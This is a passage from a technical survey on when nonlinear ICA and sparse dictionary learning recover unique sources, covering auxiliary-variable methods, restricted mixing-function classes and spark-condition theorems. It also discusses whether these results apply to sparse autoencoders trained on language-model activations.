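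The variability condition fails if distance r and direction are the true sources. The direction has the same distribution for every thrower, and changing the thrower only adds a multiple of r² and a constant to the log density of the distance. The difference in w between any two throwers is therefore a multiple of (r, 0, 1, 0). Two sources require four linearly independent differences, and these throwers supply only one, however many of them there are. But a single thrower with larger vertical errors than horizontal ones would rule out distance and direction as the sources, because that person's wide misses would tend to be above or below the centre, so direction would depend on distance.

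Even a large change in the source distributions can fail to restore uniqueness. If the sources are independent Gaussians with variance one and u changes only their means, any rotation of them gives independent Gaussians with variance one and rotated means. This holds for every value of u, however far apart the means are. Changing u doesn't change the curvatures of the log-densities, so half the entries of each difference in w are zero.

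Hyvärinen and colleagues generalise this with exponential families. Suppose the log density of each source has the form

log p(zᵢ | u) = baseline(zᵢ) + λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) − normaliser(u).

The functions T are fixed, and u acts only through the weights λ. If k = 1, each source contributes only one direction to the differences in w, so there are at most n directions and the variability condition can't hold. If k is 2 or more, the condition holds almost surely, provided that the weights vary independently over a large enough set and the slope and curvature of the functions Tᵢⱼ are not all proportional.

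The paper adds that Gaussians with changing mean and variance are also too simple, but this seems to be a mistake. Their functions are z and z², whose first and second derivatives are (1, 0) and (2z, 2). These pairs are not proportional, so such sources meet the paper's condition.

When k = 1, a weaker theorem applies. It requires only n + 1 values of u with linearly independent effects on the weights, and it identifies the functions Tᵢ(zᵢ) up to an unknown linear map. For Gaussians with shifting means, Tᵢ(zᵢ) is zᵢ itself, so the method removes the nonlinearity but leaves a linear mixture, in which each coordinate may still combine all the sources. If the sources are also independent in the data as a whole, and at most one of them is Gaussian there, linear ICA can then separate them.

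### Time as the auxiliary variable

In a recording, u can be the time. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments and trained a network to predict which segment each data point came from. The prediction task serves only to train the network's last hidden layer. The classifier applies a linear map to this layer, and the result must reproduce the differences between the segments' log densities. If each source has one function q(zᵢ) whose weight changes between segments, those differences are weighted sums of q(z₁), …, q(zₙ). The hidden layer therefore contains these functions up to an invertible linear map, provided that the n sources' weights change in linearly independent ways across segments.

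Linear ICA then separates the functions from one another. This last step works only if the functions are independent over the whole recording, and they would not be if, say, all the sources grew louder at the same moments.

q is often the square or the absolute value, because the typical case is a source whose variance changes. Recovering q(zᵢ) alone would give each source's size but not its sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign can also be recovered when q depends only on |zᵢ| and is strictly monotonic in it. The points where zᵢ = 0 form a surface that divides the space of observations in two, and the sign is the same throughout each part. They warn that recovering the sign may be very hard in practice. In their simulations with 20 sources, the classifier performed better than chance, but training became harder as they added layers to the mixing network.

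This method can't find a source whose distribution never changes, because such a source contributes nothing to the differences between segments. In *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (2017), the same two researchers used temporal dependence instead. They trained a network to tell real stretches of a time series from stretches with their time points shuffled, with the previous observation as u. This method, called permutation-contrastive learning, recovers the sources up to order and reshaping, even if their distributions are constant and identical, as long as each source depends on its own past strongly enough and in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way. It recovers Gaussian sources only up to a linear map.

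Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, showed that dependence across time or space can restore uniqueness without a separately observed u. In their theorem, each source's values at two times or places must be dependent almost everywhere, and in any region at most one source may have a dependence of a certain nearly Gaussian form, a restriction similar to the one in Comon's theorem. The sources are again recovered up to order and reshaping. The observations may contain noise of unknown distribution, as long as the noise is independent from one time or place to the next and the noise-free data meet some further conditions.

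### Labels and paired views

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) changes one part of the variational autoencoder to fit a full model of how the data arise, with class labels as u. The standard version assumes the same distribution of latent numbers for every input, so rotations and other measure-preserving maps cannot be detected. In the identifiable variational autoencoder, a second function computes the weights λ of an exponential family for each latent number from u. The model also allows more observed variables than sources and adds noise of known distribution to the observations.

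The guarantee again has two levels. In general, the model recovers the functions T of the sources up to a linear map. According to Khemakhem and colleagues, one can often reduce this map to a reordering by excluding families in which, roughly speaking, only the mean changes. A label that changes only the sources' means is therefore less informative than one that also changes their variances. The model still assumes conditional independence, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticises it because it can't represent sources that still depend on each other once u is known.

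The auxiliary variable can also be a second view of the same sources, as in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), where a different nonlinear function mixes the sources in each view. The second view must include an independent random disturbance of each source, because otherwise it would be a function of the first and add no information. The disturbance must also meet a version of the variability condition. If the sources and the disturbances are both Gaussian with fixed variances, the second view changes only the conditional means of the sources, and rotations of the sources still cannot be ruled out. With a suitable disturbance, the theorem shows that the sources can be recovered up to order and reshaping.

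### How much data the theorems need

All of these guarantees assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu (2022) gave the first bound for finite samples in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. They study the classifier that separates real pairs from random ones, and measure error as the average squared size of the mixed second derivatives of v, the map from recovered to true sources. With N samples, their bound on this error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), down to a floor that depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal classifier. Halving the part above the floor takes sixteen times as much data. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network's weights, so it is little help in planning an experiment.

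Even if all these mixed derivatives are zero, a true source can depend on more than one recovered source, contrary to what Lyu and Fu claim. For example, every mixed second derivative of the map v = (z′₁ + z′₂, z′₁ − z′₂) is zero, but both outputs depend on both inputs. A small error by this measure therefore doesn't show that the sources are separated. The products of first derivatives must also be small. This gap in their interpretation may be fixable, because the infinite-data proof controls both sets of quantities and the finite-sample argument bounds a longer list of terms that includes the mixed derivatives.

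Their experiments tested the effect of network size. With two simulated sources and five time frames, recovery improved as they widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer, then tended to get worse. This fits their prediction that a small network approximates the ideal classifier badly and a large one overfits. They used only two sample sizes, 5,000 and 10,000, which is too few to test the rate.

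A much stronger claim appears in a recent preprint by Jiang (2026), *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. Let ε be one minus the average correlation between recovered and true sources, d the number of sources, δ the allowed probability of failure and Δ a measure of how much u changes the sources. Jiang claims that the number of samples needed is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

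and that no method can do better. The error would then fall in proportion to n^(−1/2).

The preprint's own experiments don't support this. Across 15 training set-ups, the best result was an error proportional to n^(−0.0014). At that rate, going from 500 samples to 10,000 would reduce the error by about 0.4 per cent, compared with the predicted 78 per cent. Jiang attributes the difference to imperfect optimisation, but starting training near the true solution only reduced the error from 0.576 to 0.513. The preprint also reports that 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10 with ten sources in one experiment, but errors were between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same number of samples and sources and the same Δ.

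The theory has problems too. Jiang defines Δ as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between the source distributions for any two values of u. But Δ can be positive even when the contrastive objective can't distinguish the sources from a rotation of them, as with Gaussians whose means shift with u. The argument that no method can do better relies on a family of problems that all share one mixing function, so a method that always applied the inverse of that function would solve them all without any data. Neither the rate nor its optimality is therefore established, and there is still no reliable estimate of how much data these methods need.

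### Could language-model activations supply such a variable?

If the observations are a language model's activation vectors y, several quantities could serve as u: the position of a word in the text, the activations at the previous word, the language or topic of the document, a paraphrase as a second view, or the next word, which is a kind of label. The easiest requirement to meet is that the mixing function stay constant, because the network's weights don't change between texts, but the way the latent variables give rise to text must also stay the same.

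Conditional independence is much less plausible. Among English news articles, features for parliaments and elections will still tend to occur together. Conditioning on the previous activations doesn't solve this, because a single new word can activate many features at once, as "Paris" might for cities, capitals and France. A more detailed u could account for these dependencies, but it must not be computed from y alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a u that is the sum of two sources. Conditioning on the sum makes the sources dependent, because each then determines the other. A neighbouring layer's activations on the same text are a doubtful choice for a similar reason, since they may be mostly a function of y.

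For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and as many sources, the variability condition would require at least 8,193 values of u with sufficiently different effects on the sources. A few dozen languages or topics would be far too few, although positions and previous activations take many more values. With superposition, no smooth invertible map can take all combinations of feature values to activation vectors, so the theorems don't apply.

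Sparse features also violate the main theorem's assumption of smooth densities, because a feature that is usually exactly zero has a density with a spike at zero. Suppose the topic of a document changes how often a feature is active, but not the distribution of its strength when active. Changing the topic then multiplies the density of the non-zero values by a constant, which shifts the log density without affecting its slope or curvature. The differences in w are therefore all zero, even if the feature is a hundred times more common in one topic than in another. The useful information is in the pattern of zeros, which the theorem doesn't use.

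Paraphrases have the opposite weakness. The method needs every source to be disturbed separately and at random, but a good paraphrase leaves most features of the meaning unchanged and changes features of the wording together.

A version of these methods might still be possible for language models, perhaps for a small group of features that vary independently. But researchers usually train sparse autoencoders without an auxiliary variable. The autoencoder receives activation vectors one at a time, usually in shuffled order, and its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active coefficients. Two dictionaries that do equally well on both get the same score, even if only one has coefficients that stay independent within each topic or stretch of text.

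## How restricting the mixing function restores uniqueness

An auxiliary variable restores uniqueness by limiting the source distributions that can explain the data. The other way is to limit the mixing functions, as linear ICA does. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a theorem on how limits on the mixing functions combine with assumptions about the source distributions. The theorem applies to data without an auxiliary variable, and the paper leaves the extension to data with one for future work.

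### The intersection theorem

Suppose two models fit the same data, one with sources z and mixing function f, the other with sources z′ and mixing function f′. Define

τ = f′⁻¹∘f, which means that f′ = f∘τ⁻¹.

This map takes the first set of sources to the second, so τ(z) has the same distribution as z′. The second model is a valid alternative only if the distribution of τ(z) is an allowed source distribution and f∘τ⁻¹ is an allowed mixing function. Conversely, any τ that meets both conditions gives a valid alternative, because applying f∘τ⁻¹ to τ(z) gives f(z) again. The maps that meet both conditions are therefore exactly the ones that can't be ruled out from the data. If they all make only harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling the sources, the model is identifiable up to those changes.

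The theorem needs the mixing functions to be continuous and one-to-one, and all the allowed source distributions must agree on which sets have probability zero. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved a version for noiseless mixtures in 2023. Squires and Ravikumar extended it to some noisy mixtures, such as f(z) plus Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance.

If f and f′ are both invertible matrices, then so is τ, and every invertible matrix passes the test on mixing functions. Requiring independent sources with variance one leaves only rotations and reflections. Allowing at most one Gaussian source then leaves only reordering and changes of sign. (Squires and Ravikumar list only reordering, but flipping a source's sign also passes both tests.) Forré proves that the sources of a linear mixture remain identifiable even when unknown Gaussian noise with any covariance is added, provided that the matrix has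 full column rank and no source contains an independent Gaussian part.

If f may be any smooth invertible map, the test on mixing functions excludes no smooth invertible τ. Every measure-preserving map therefore passes, and there are again infinitely many solutions. A useful class should be large enough to include realistic mixing functions, but small enough that composing f with a measure-preserving map that mixes the sources usually gives a function outside the class.

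### Linear mixtures with distorted sensors

A microphone may respond nonlinearly to the sound that reaches it, even though the sounds themselves add linearly. In a post-nonlinear mixture, each observation is a separate invertible function of a linear mixture:

xᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢₙzₙ).

Taleb and Jutten proved that sources can't be separated from general nonlinear mixtures without distortion, then turned to the post-nonlinear model in *Source separation in post-nonlinear mixtures* (1999). *Separability of analytic postnonlinear blind source separation with bounded sources* (Theis and Gruber, 2004) proves uniqueness using only the edges of the data.

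Independent sources with bounded ranges fill a rectangle, and linear mixing turns it into a parallelogram. Distortion usually bends the parallelogram's edges. Suppose the sources run from 0 to 1 and the linear mixtures are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. Let h₁ and h₂ be whatever distortion remains after the analyst's attempt to correct it, with h₁(0) = h₂(0) = 0. If the analyst's final components are independent, they also fill a rectangle, so h₁ and h₂ must turn the parallelogram into another parallelogram. The two edges that meet at the origin consist of the points (t, t) and (t, 2t). They stay straight only if there are constants b and c such that

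h₂(t) = b·h₁(t) and h₂(2t) = c·h₁(t).

It follows that h₂(2t) = (c/b)·h₂(t), and comparing slopes at t = 0 shows that c/b = 2. Differentiating both sides then gives h₂′(2t) = h₂′(t). The slope at any point therefore equals the slope at half that distance from zero, at a quarter, and so on down to the slope at zero. So h₂ is linear on this part of its range, and h₁ must be too. The same argument from the opposite corner proves linearity on the rest. Linear ICA can then separate the remaining linear mixture, so the sources are unique up to order, scale and a constant shift.

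The theorem has two conditions on the matrix. First, each observation must combine at least two sources, since otherwise the distortion may be undetectable. For example, if the matrix is the identity, the observations are independent whatever the distortion. Second, no two columns may have entries that differ only in sign after rescaling. For the columns (1, 2) and (1, −2), Theis and Gruber construct a curved distortion that maps the parallelogram exactly onto itself. The resulting components fill the correct square but are not independent, so a method that uses only the edges would miss the distortion, whereas a full test of independence would detect it. *Identifiability of post-nonlinear mixtures* (Achard and Jutten, 2005) proves identifiability under weak assumptions on the matrix and the source densities.

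Lyu and Fu show in *Provable Subspace Identification Under Post-Nonlinear Mixtures* that the distortion can be removed even when the sources are dependent, if there are more observations than sources. Three linear mixtures of two sources, for example, always lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, so the analyst can look for a separate correction to each observation that puts the data back on a plane. For almost every mixing matrix, this recovers each linear mixture up to scale and shift if there are at most K(K + 1)/2 observations, where K is the number of sources that can still vary when the others are held fixed. With ten such sources and no others, the method needs between 11 and 55 observations. It removes only the distortion, so separating the sources still requires a theorem about linear mixtures.

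### Conformal maps

A conformal map preserves angles. At each point z it stretches space equally in all directions, although the amount may vary from point to point. Its Jacobian has the form λ(z)O(z), where λ(z) is a non-zero number and O(z) is a rotation or reflection.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that conformal mixtures of two sources are identifiable up to a rotation if one point of the map is known. Buchholz and colleagues later proved that conformal mixtures of three or more sources are identifiable up to the order and signs of the sources, a shift and one common scale. They assume that at most one source is Gaussian and that the densities are reasonably smooth. For two sources, they prove the same result without the known point when each source has a bounded range and its density there is bounded above and away from zero.

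Conformal maps are a narrow class in three or more dimensions. Liouville's 1850 theorem shows that each one is built from shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and inversion, which sends x to x/|x|². Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, consider this class too restrictive for most processes that generate real data.

There are many more conformal maps when the observations have more dimensions than the sources. Consider

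f(z₁, z₂) = (cos z₁, sin z₁, z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 3. This function rolls a flat square into part of a cylinder. The columns of its Jacobian are (−sin z₁, cos z₁, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular and have length one, so distances along the surface stay the same. Suppose another distance-preserving map f′ produces the same data. Then τ = f′⁻¹∘f preserves distances in the plane, so it can only be a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. Because the sources are independent and uniform, the argument for linear ICA excludes every rotation that isn't a multiple of 90°. The sources are therefore unique up to order, sign and shift, even though the mixing function is curved. Buchholz and colleagues credit the general result for distance-preserving maps to Horan and co-authors (2021).

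### Maps with perpendicular influences

Gresele and colleagues propose a larger class, in which changing two different sources moves the observations in perpendicular directions. That is, the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal, although their lengths may differ. Their approach, called independent mechanism analysis, is based on the idea from causality research that the separate parts of a process that generates data don't carry information about one another. Here, these parts are the sources' influences on the observations.

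One can measure how far a mixing function is from meeting the condition by adding the logarithms of the lengths of the Jacobian's columns, subtracting the logarithm of the absolute value of its determinant, and averaging over the sources. The result is never negative and is zero only if the columns are perpendicular. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that the result doesn't change if we reorder the sources or transform each one separately.

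The condition excludes Darmois's construction except in trivial cases. For two observations, the Jacobian of Darmois's solution has columns of the form (a, b) and (0, c), because the first observation depends only on the first component. Since c can't be zero, the columns are perpendicular only if b = 0. The second observation then depends only on the second component, so the observations were already independent.

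It also excludes the disc map. Suppose the true mixing function copies the sources, so its columns are perpendicular. The disc map turns inner rings further than outer ones, which shears the grid of coordinate lines. With θ = 160°, the two columns of the rival mixing function at the point (0.7, 0.5) are only about 25.5° apart.

The condition helps only if the true mixing function meets it. In the earlier example, where the analyst observes z₁ and the total z₁ + z₂, the influences of the true sources are only 45° apart, and the measure equals ln √2, or about 0.35. It averages only about 0.13 for the wrong components that Darmois's construction produced from the total, so an analyst who relied on this measure would choose them over the true sources.

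Some spurious solutions also survive when the condition holds. In the darts example with a single thrower, the dart's distance and direction from the centre are an alternative pair of sources to its horizontal and vertical errors. Increasing the distance moves the dart outwards, and changing the direction moves it around the centre. These movements are perpendicular, so both pairs of sources meet the condition. Buchholz and colleagues prove that polar coordinates give a spurious solution of this kind whenever the observed distribution has a smooth density and is unchanged by every rotation about its centre. They think a uniqueness theorem would have to exclude such data, as Comon's theorem excludes Gaussian sources. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sources are unique in typical cases.

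### Local and global identifiability

Buchholz and colleagues do prove that maps with perpendicular influences are locally identifiable. Global identifiability, the kind discussed so far, means that every function in the class that fits the data differs from the true mixing function only by harmless changes. Local identifiability rules out only the alternatives that one can reach by gradually deforming the true mixing function.

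Suppose the sources are uniform on a square or cube, and a family of mixing functions f_t starts at the true function f₀ and varies analytically with t. Their theorem shows that every f_t must equal f₀ if every f_t has a Jacobian with perpendicular columns, produces the same distribution of observations, and equals f₀ near the boundary. This is false without the condition on the columns, because turning the disc by an angle that grows gradually with t meets all the other requirements. They also prove that the family must stay at f₀ even if the boundary may move, for almost every f₀ that scales each source separately and then rotates the result.

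A rival solution could still exist far from the true function, with no path of valid solutions between them. Buchholz and colleagues expect the solutions typically to be isolated points, whereas those for general smooth mixing functions form an infinite-dimensional family. Their theorem also covers a mixing function that changes over time. An analyst who knows the function at the start, and knows its behaviour near the boundary throughout, can use unlabelled data to track how it changes inside the boundary. An analyst with only unlabelled data lacks that starting point and may find the wrong solution.

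### Maps that preserve volume

A mixing function whose Jacobian determinant equals 1 can bend and stretch space but can't change volumes. This restriction is too weak by itself to restore uniqueness. Buchholz and colleagues prove that, for essentially any smooth source density, a continuous family of different volume-preserving functions produces the same data, even if the analyst knows the exact distribution of the sources.

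With two sources, we can construct such a family by treating their joint density as the height of a hill. Let every point move along its contour line with velocity

(−∂p/∂z₂, ∂p/∂z₁).

The density at a moving point doesn't change, because the point stays on its contour. The flow also preserves area, because its divergence, −∂²p/∂z₁∂z₂ + ∂²p/∂z₂∂z₁, is zero. It therefore leaves the distribution of the sources unchanged, and combining it with any volume-preserving mixing function gives another volume-preserving mixing function. For two independent standard Gaussians, the contours are circles, and the flow rotates each circle at a speed that depends on its radius. If the density is uniform, there are no contours, but the disc map also preserves area and leaves the distribution unchanged.

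Buchholz and colleagues compare conformal maps to movements of a rigid solid and volume-preserving maps to stirring a liquid. With ten sources, being conformal imposes 54 equations on the Jacobian at each point, while preserving volume imposes only one. Preserving volume can still be useful together with other assumptions. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) report in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* that Yang and co-authors used it to reduce the number of values that an auxiliary variable must take.

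### Sources that affect different observations

Zheng et al. restrict which sources affect which observations but otherwise allow any smooth invertible mixing function. Their condition, structural sparsity, requires that for each source, some set of observations has only that source in common. Equivalently, no source may affect every observation that another source affects. For example, let x₁ depend on z₁ and z₂, x₂ on z₂ and z₃, and x₃ on z₃ and z₁. Then z₁ is the only source that affects both x₁ and x₃, z₂ is the only one that affects both x₁ and x₂, and z₃ is the only one that affects both x₂ and x₃.

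The analyst must also choose a solution whose Jacobian has no more non-zero entries than the true one, where an entry counts as non-zero if it differs from zero anywhere. In the example, each true source affects two observations, so the true Jacobian has six non-zero entries. If changing one rival source altered both z₁ and z₂, it would affect all three observations. In general, we can pair each true source with a different rival source that affects at least the same observations. A rival source that mixes two true sources would affect additional observations, because neither true source's set contains the other's, and the rival Jacobian would then have more non-zero entries than the true one. The true sources are therefore unique up to order and an invertible function of each.

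This argument assumes that effects don't cancel. If a rival source changes z₁ and z₂ in opposite ways, their effects on x₁ might cancel everywhere and leave a zero in the Jacobian. The theorem therefore requires the sources' influences on each observation to vary enough across source values. This excludes linear mixtures, whose influences are constant. Zheng and colleagues prove separately that even Gaussian sources are identifiable in the linear case if the mixing matrix is sparse enough and a similar assumption rules out cancellation, because rotating the sources would fill in some of the matrix's zeros. Part of the nonlinear theorem's assumption concerns the rival solution as well as the true one, so we can't check it from the true mixing function alone. Zheng and colleagues argue that the assumption almost always holds.

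Structural sparsity is hard to satisfy when there are few sources. With two, it requires one observation that depends only on z₁ and another that depends only on z₂, so the analyst already has both sources up to reshaping. The condition becomes easier to meet as the number of observations grows. Zheng and Zhang extend the theorem to data with more observations than sources, such as images, where a few dozen properties may affect millions of pixels. They also show how to recover the sparse, independent sources when the others are dependent or affect too many observations, but they need an auxiliary variable that changes the distribution of those other sources.

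The following table compares the classes for independent sources without an auxiliary variable.

| Class of mixing functions | Restriction | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One invertible matrix everywhere | Order and scale, with at most one Gaussian source |
| Post-nonlinear | A matrix, then a separate invertible function for each observation | Order, scale and shift, for bounded sources and suitable matrices |
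| Conformal | Equal stretching in every direction at each point | Order, signs, shift and a common scale, with at most one Gaussian source |
| Orthogonal columns | Different sources move the observations in perpendicular directions | Locally, only harmless changes. Globally, there are known exceptions and a conjecture for typical cases |
| Structural sparsity | No source's set of affected observations contains another's | Order and reshaping, if the analyst chooses a sparse enough solution and effects don't cancel |
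| Volume-preserving | Determinant equal to 1 | Infinitely many mixtures of the sources |
| All smooth invertible maps | None | Infinitely many mixtures of the sources |

### Which of these classes could describe activations?

Linearity is sufficient for unique sources under the conditions of Comon's theorem, but it isn't necessary, so the features might still be unique if h, the map from features to activations, is nonlinear. To claim this, researchers would need a reason to believe that h belongs to one of the other classes, and a method that searches within that class. Most sparse autoencoders search only among linear maps. Trained on the rolled sheet, such an autoencoder would describe each point as a sum of fixed directions in three-dimensional space, whereas z₁ is an angle around the cylinder.

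Post-nonlinear mixtures resemble a common step in neural networks, which applies a fixed function separately to each entry of a linear map's output. If the entries before this step are linear mixtures of the features, the entries after it are a post-nonlinear mixture, provided the function is invertible. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not invertible. Even when the function is invertible, researchers already know what it is and can study the values before it is applied, so the post-nonlinear model adds little to the assumption that those values are linear in the features.

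Structural sparsity seems unlikely to hold for activations. A feature whose direction has non-zero entries in every coordinate affects every entry of the activation vector. Two such features affect the same set of entries, which violates the condition. Zheng and colleagues report results suggesting that their conditions may hold for images, but this is evidence about the map from latent variables to pixels (g), not about h. The condition also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the activation vectors would usually destroy the pattern of zeros.

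Rotating the activations does not affect whether h is conformal or whether its Jacobian has orthogonal columns. If h were conformal, every feature would move the activations by the same amount at a given point, at least after rescaling each feature, and there is no obvious reason to expect this in a network. Orthogonal columns are more plausible, because two random directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions are typically about one degree from perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is around 1/64). *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the orthogonal-columns approach to data with more dimensions than sources and shows that it still avoids several known spurious solutions. One could test for orthogonality by changing one property of a generated image at a time and measuring the angles between the resulting changes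 in the activations.

However, the local theorem covers only exact perpendicularity. Buchholz and colleagues point out that a function whose Jacobian is close to a rotation everywhere must itself be close to a single rotation, but they leave similar results for the other classes to future work. Squires and Ravikumar also leave open what happens when the true model lies slightly outside the assumed class. The same problem arises for the assumption of linearity if activations are only approximately linear in the features.

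Superposition is a more basic obstacle, because the results for particular classes in this section need at least as many observed dimensions as sources. But the intersection theorem itself needs the mixing function to be one-to-one only on the source vectors that the model allows. A matrix with more columns than rows can meet this requirement if those vectors are sparse enough.

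## What the uniqueness theorems for sparse features assume

The argument that sparse features are unique, even when there are more features than dimensions, has five premises:

1. The map from features to activations is linear, so y = Az.
2. At most k entries of z are non-zero for any one input.
3. No 2k columns of A are linearly dependent. In other words, a weighted sum of 2k columns is zero only if all the weights are zero.
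4. The data contain enough different combinations of active features, with enough variation in their strengths.
5. Training finds an optimum, meaning a dictionary of the right size and codes with at most k non-zero entries that together rebuild every activation vector exactly.

If all five are true, training recovers the true features up to order and scale. Suppose for now that the map is linear.

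### Why a sparse code can be unique

Suppose we know A and want to find z. If two codes z and z′ give the same activation vector, then A(z − z′) = 0. Each code has at most k non-zero entries, so their difference has at most 2k. A(z − z′) is therefore a weighted sum of at most 2k columns of A. By the third premise, this sum is zero only if every weight is zero, so z = z′.

For example, take six directions in four dimensions, with at most two active at a time:

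d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0),
d₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1), d₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1), d₆ = (1, 2, 3, 4).

Any four of these vectors are linearly independent. The activation vector (3, 4, 5, 6) equals 2d₅ + d₆, and no other code with two or fewer active features produces it. It also equals 3d₁ + 4d₂ + 5d₃ + 6d₄, but that code uses four features.

If d₆ is instead (1, 1, 0, 0), which is d₁ + d₂, then the vector (1, 2, 0, 0) equals both d₁ + 2d₂ and d₂ + d₆. Both codes use two features, so we can't choose between them by sparsity. This could happen in a network if the direction for "pink elephant" were the sum of those for "pink" and "elephant", and all three counted as features.

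The third premise is usually called the spark condition, after the spark of a matrix, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The condition requires at least 2k dimensions. Almost every matrix with that many rows satisfies it, because randomly chosen columns are dependent only by coincidence. Checking it for a particular matrix is much harder. With 4,096 columns and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the spark is typically intractable to compute.

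The spark condition also says nothing about errors. Two directions of length one that are one degree apart are linearly independent, so the condition holds for k = 1. But the point halfway between them is within 0.009 of both, so an error of less than one per cent makes the two codes indistinguishable. Sparse autoencoders never rebuild activations exactly, so theorems about them need a stronger condition. The usual one is the restricted isometry property,

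(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, δ is less than 1, and z is any vector with at most 2k non-zero entries. The matrix then roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, so it can't squeeze two different codes too close together. If both codes rebuild y to within ε, then A(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, and the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For the two directions one degree apart, δ is at least 0.99985, so the codes can differ by about 160 times the error.

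### Recovering the dictionary as well

In practice, A is also unknown. Hillar and Sommer (2011; journal version 2015), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is still sufficient given enough data. A single set of k·C(N, k)² sparse vectors is enough for every matrix A that satisfies the condition, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from N. If another matrix B with N columns reproduces the activation vectors that A produces from this set, using codes with at most k non-zero entries, then B is A with its columns reordered and rescaled, and the codes change to match. The theorem assumes nothing else about B and, unlike Comon's theorem, doesn't require independent or non-Gaussian sources.

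The proof is short when k = 1. It uses one activation vector for each column of A. The rival dictionary must represent each of these vectors as a multiple of one of its own columns. If two columns of A were multiples of the same rival column, they would be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. The two sets of columns therefore match one to one.

For larger k, all activation vectors with the same k active features lie in one k-dimensional subspace. If there are enough of these vectors, at least k linearly independent ones must also share a set of active features in the rival dictionary, so those features must span the same subspace. Hillar and Sommer then recover the individual directions by intersecting subspaces. For k = 2, the plane containing d₁ and d₂ meets the plane containing d₁ and d₃ only along d₁, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction too.

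This argument fails if some features never occur apart. Suppose "elephant" is never active without "animal". With directions d_e and d_a and strengths z_e and z_a, every elephant satisfies

z_a d_a + z_e d_e = (z_a − z_e) d_a + z_e (d_a + d_e).

A dictionary that replaces d_e with d_a + d_e therefore fits all the data with no more active features than the true dictionary. If the two strengths are equal, the first term on the right disappears and the alternative code is sparser than the true one, so the wrong dictionary would score better on a training objective that rewards sparsity.

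Researchers have seen something similar in trained sparse autoencoders and call it feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work in which a feature for the word "lion" may stop a feature for words beginning with L from activating, although both should apply.

The theorem also needs a lot of data. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of each combination of k active features are enough, with probability one. For 16 features with three active, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 examples are enough. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the same formula gives about 10⁹⁸ examples, far more than any dataset could contain. Fewer may be enough, and Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments that needed less data than their estimates, but the theorem can't certify the result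 of any realistic training run.

The theorem is also limited to comparing dictionaries with the same number of columns. In a real network nobody knows the number of features, so researchers must choose the dictionary's size. If it is too large, the spare columns can come to represent combinations of features, such as "pink elephant".

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested a case in which the first four premises hold. They generated 50,000 activation vectors in eight dimensions from 16 random directions, with three active at a time, and trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. A standard one is trained with a penalty on large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. They matched the learned directions with the true ones and measured the average cosine similarity, which would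 be 1 for perfect recovery. It was 0.97 for TopK, which had been given the correct k, and 0.63 for the standard autoencoder. The right answer was unique in both cases, so the standard autoencoder's lower score must be a failure of the training method.

### One dictionary, two codes

If A satisfies the spark condition and the codes are sparse enough, a unique dictionary also gives unique codes. Otherwise, two training runs can find the same dictionary but assign different codes to the same data. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for at least one dictionary, every continuous encoder (the part of the autoencoder that computes the code) has an alternative that rebuilds the data equally well but sometimes activates different features.

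Their construction places two pairs of directions in the same plane. For example, the first pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second (2, 1) and (1, 2). The vector (3, 3) is three times the sum of the first pair and also the sum of the second pair. Every other vector in the plane can be written with either pair, so one encoder could always use the first pair and another the second.

This theorem establishes only that one such dictionary exists, though Nelson and colleagues call it an impossibility theorem and present it in their abstract as showing that sparse autoencoders are "highly unstable". The dictionary violates the spark condition by design, and all its columns lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so it would fit most real activations very poorly. The theorem does show that comparing the dictionaries from two runs isn't enough to establish that their codes agree.

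The same paper also proves a positive result for two autoencoders trained on the same data. It has three main conditions besides low reconstruction error:

- The restricted isometry property must hold for the features active in any two observed inputs taken together. It need not hold for every possible set of 2k features.
- For every feature, there must be two inputs that have only that feature in common.
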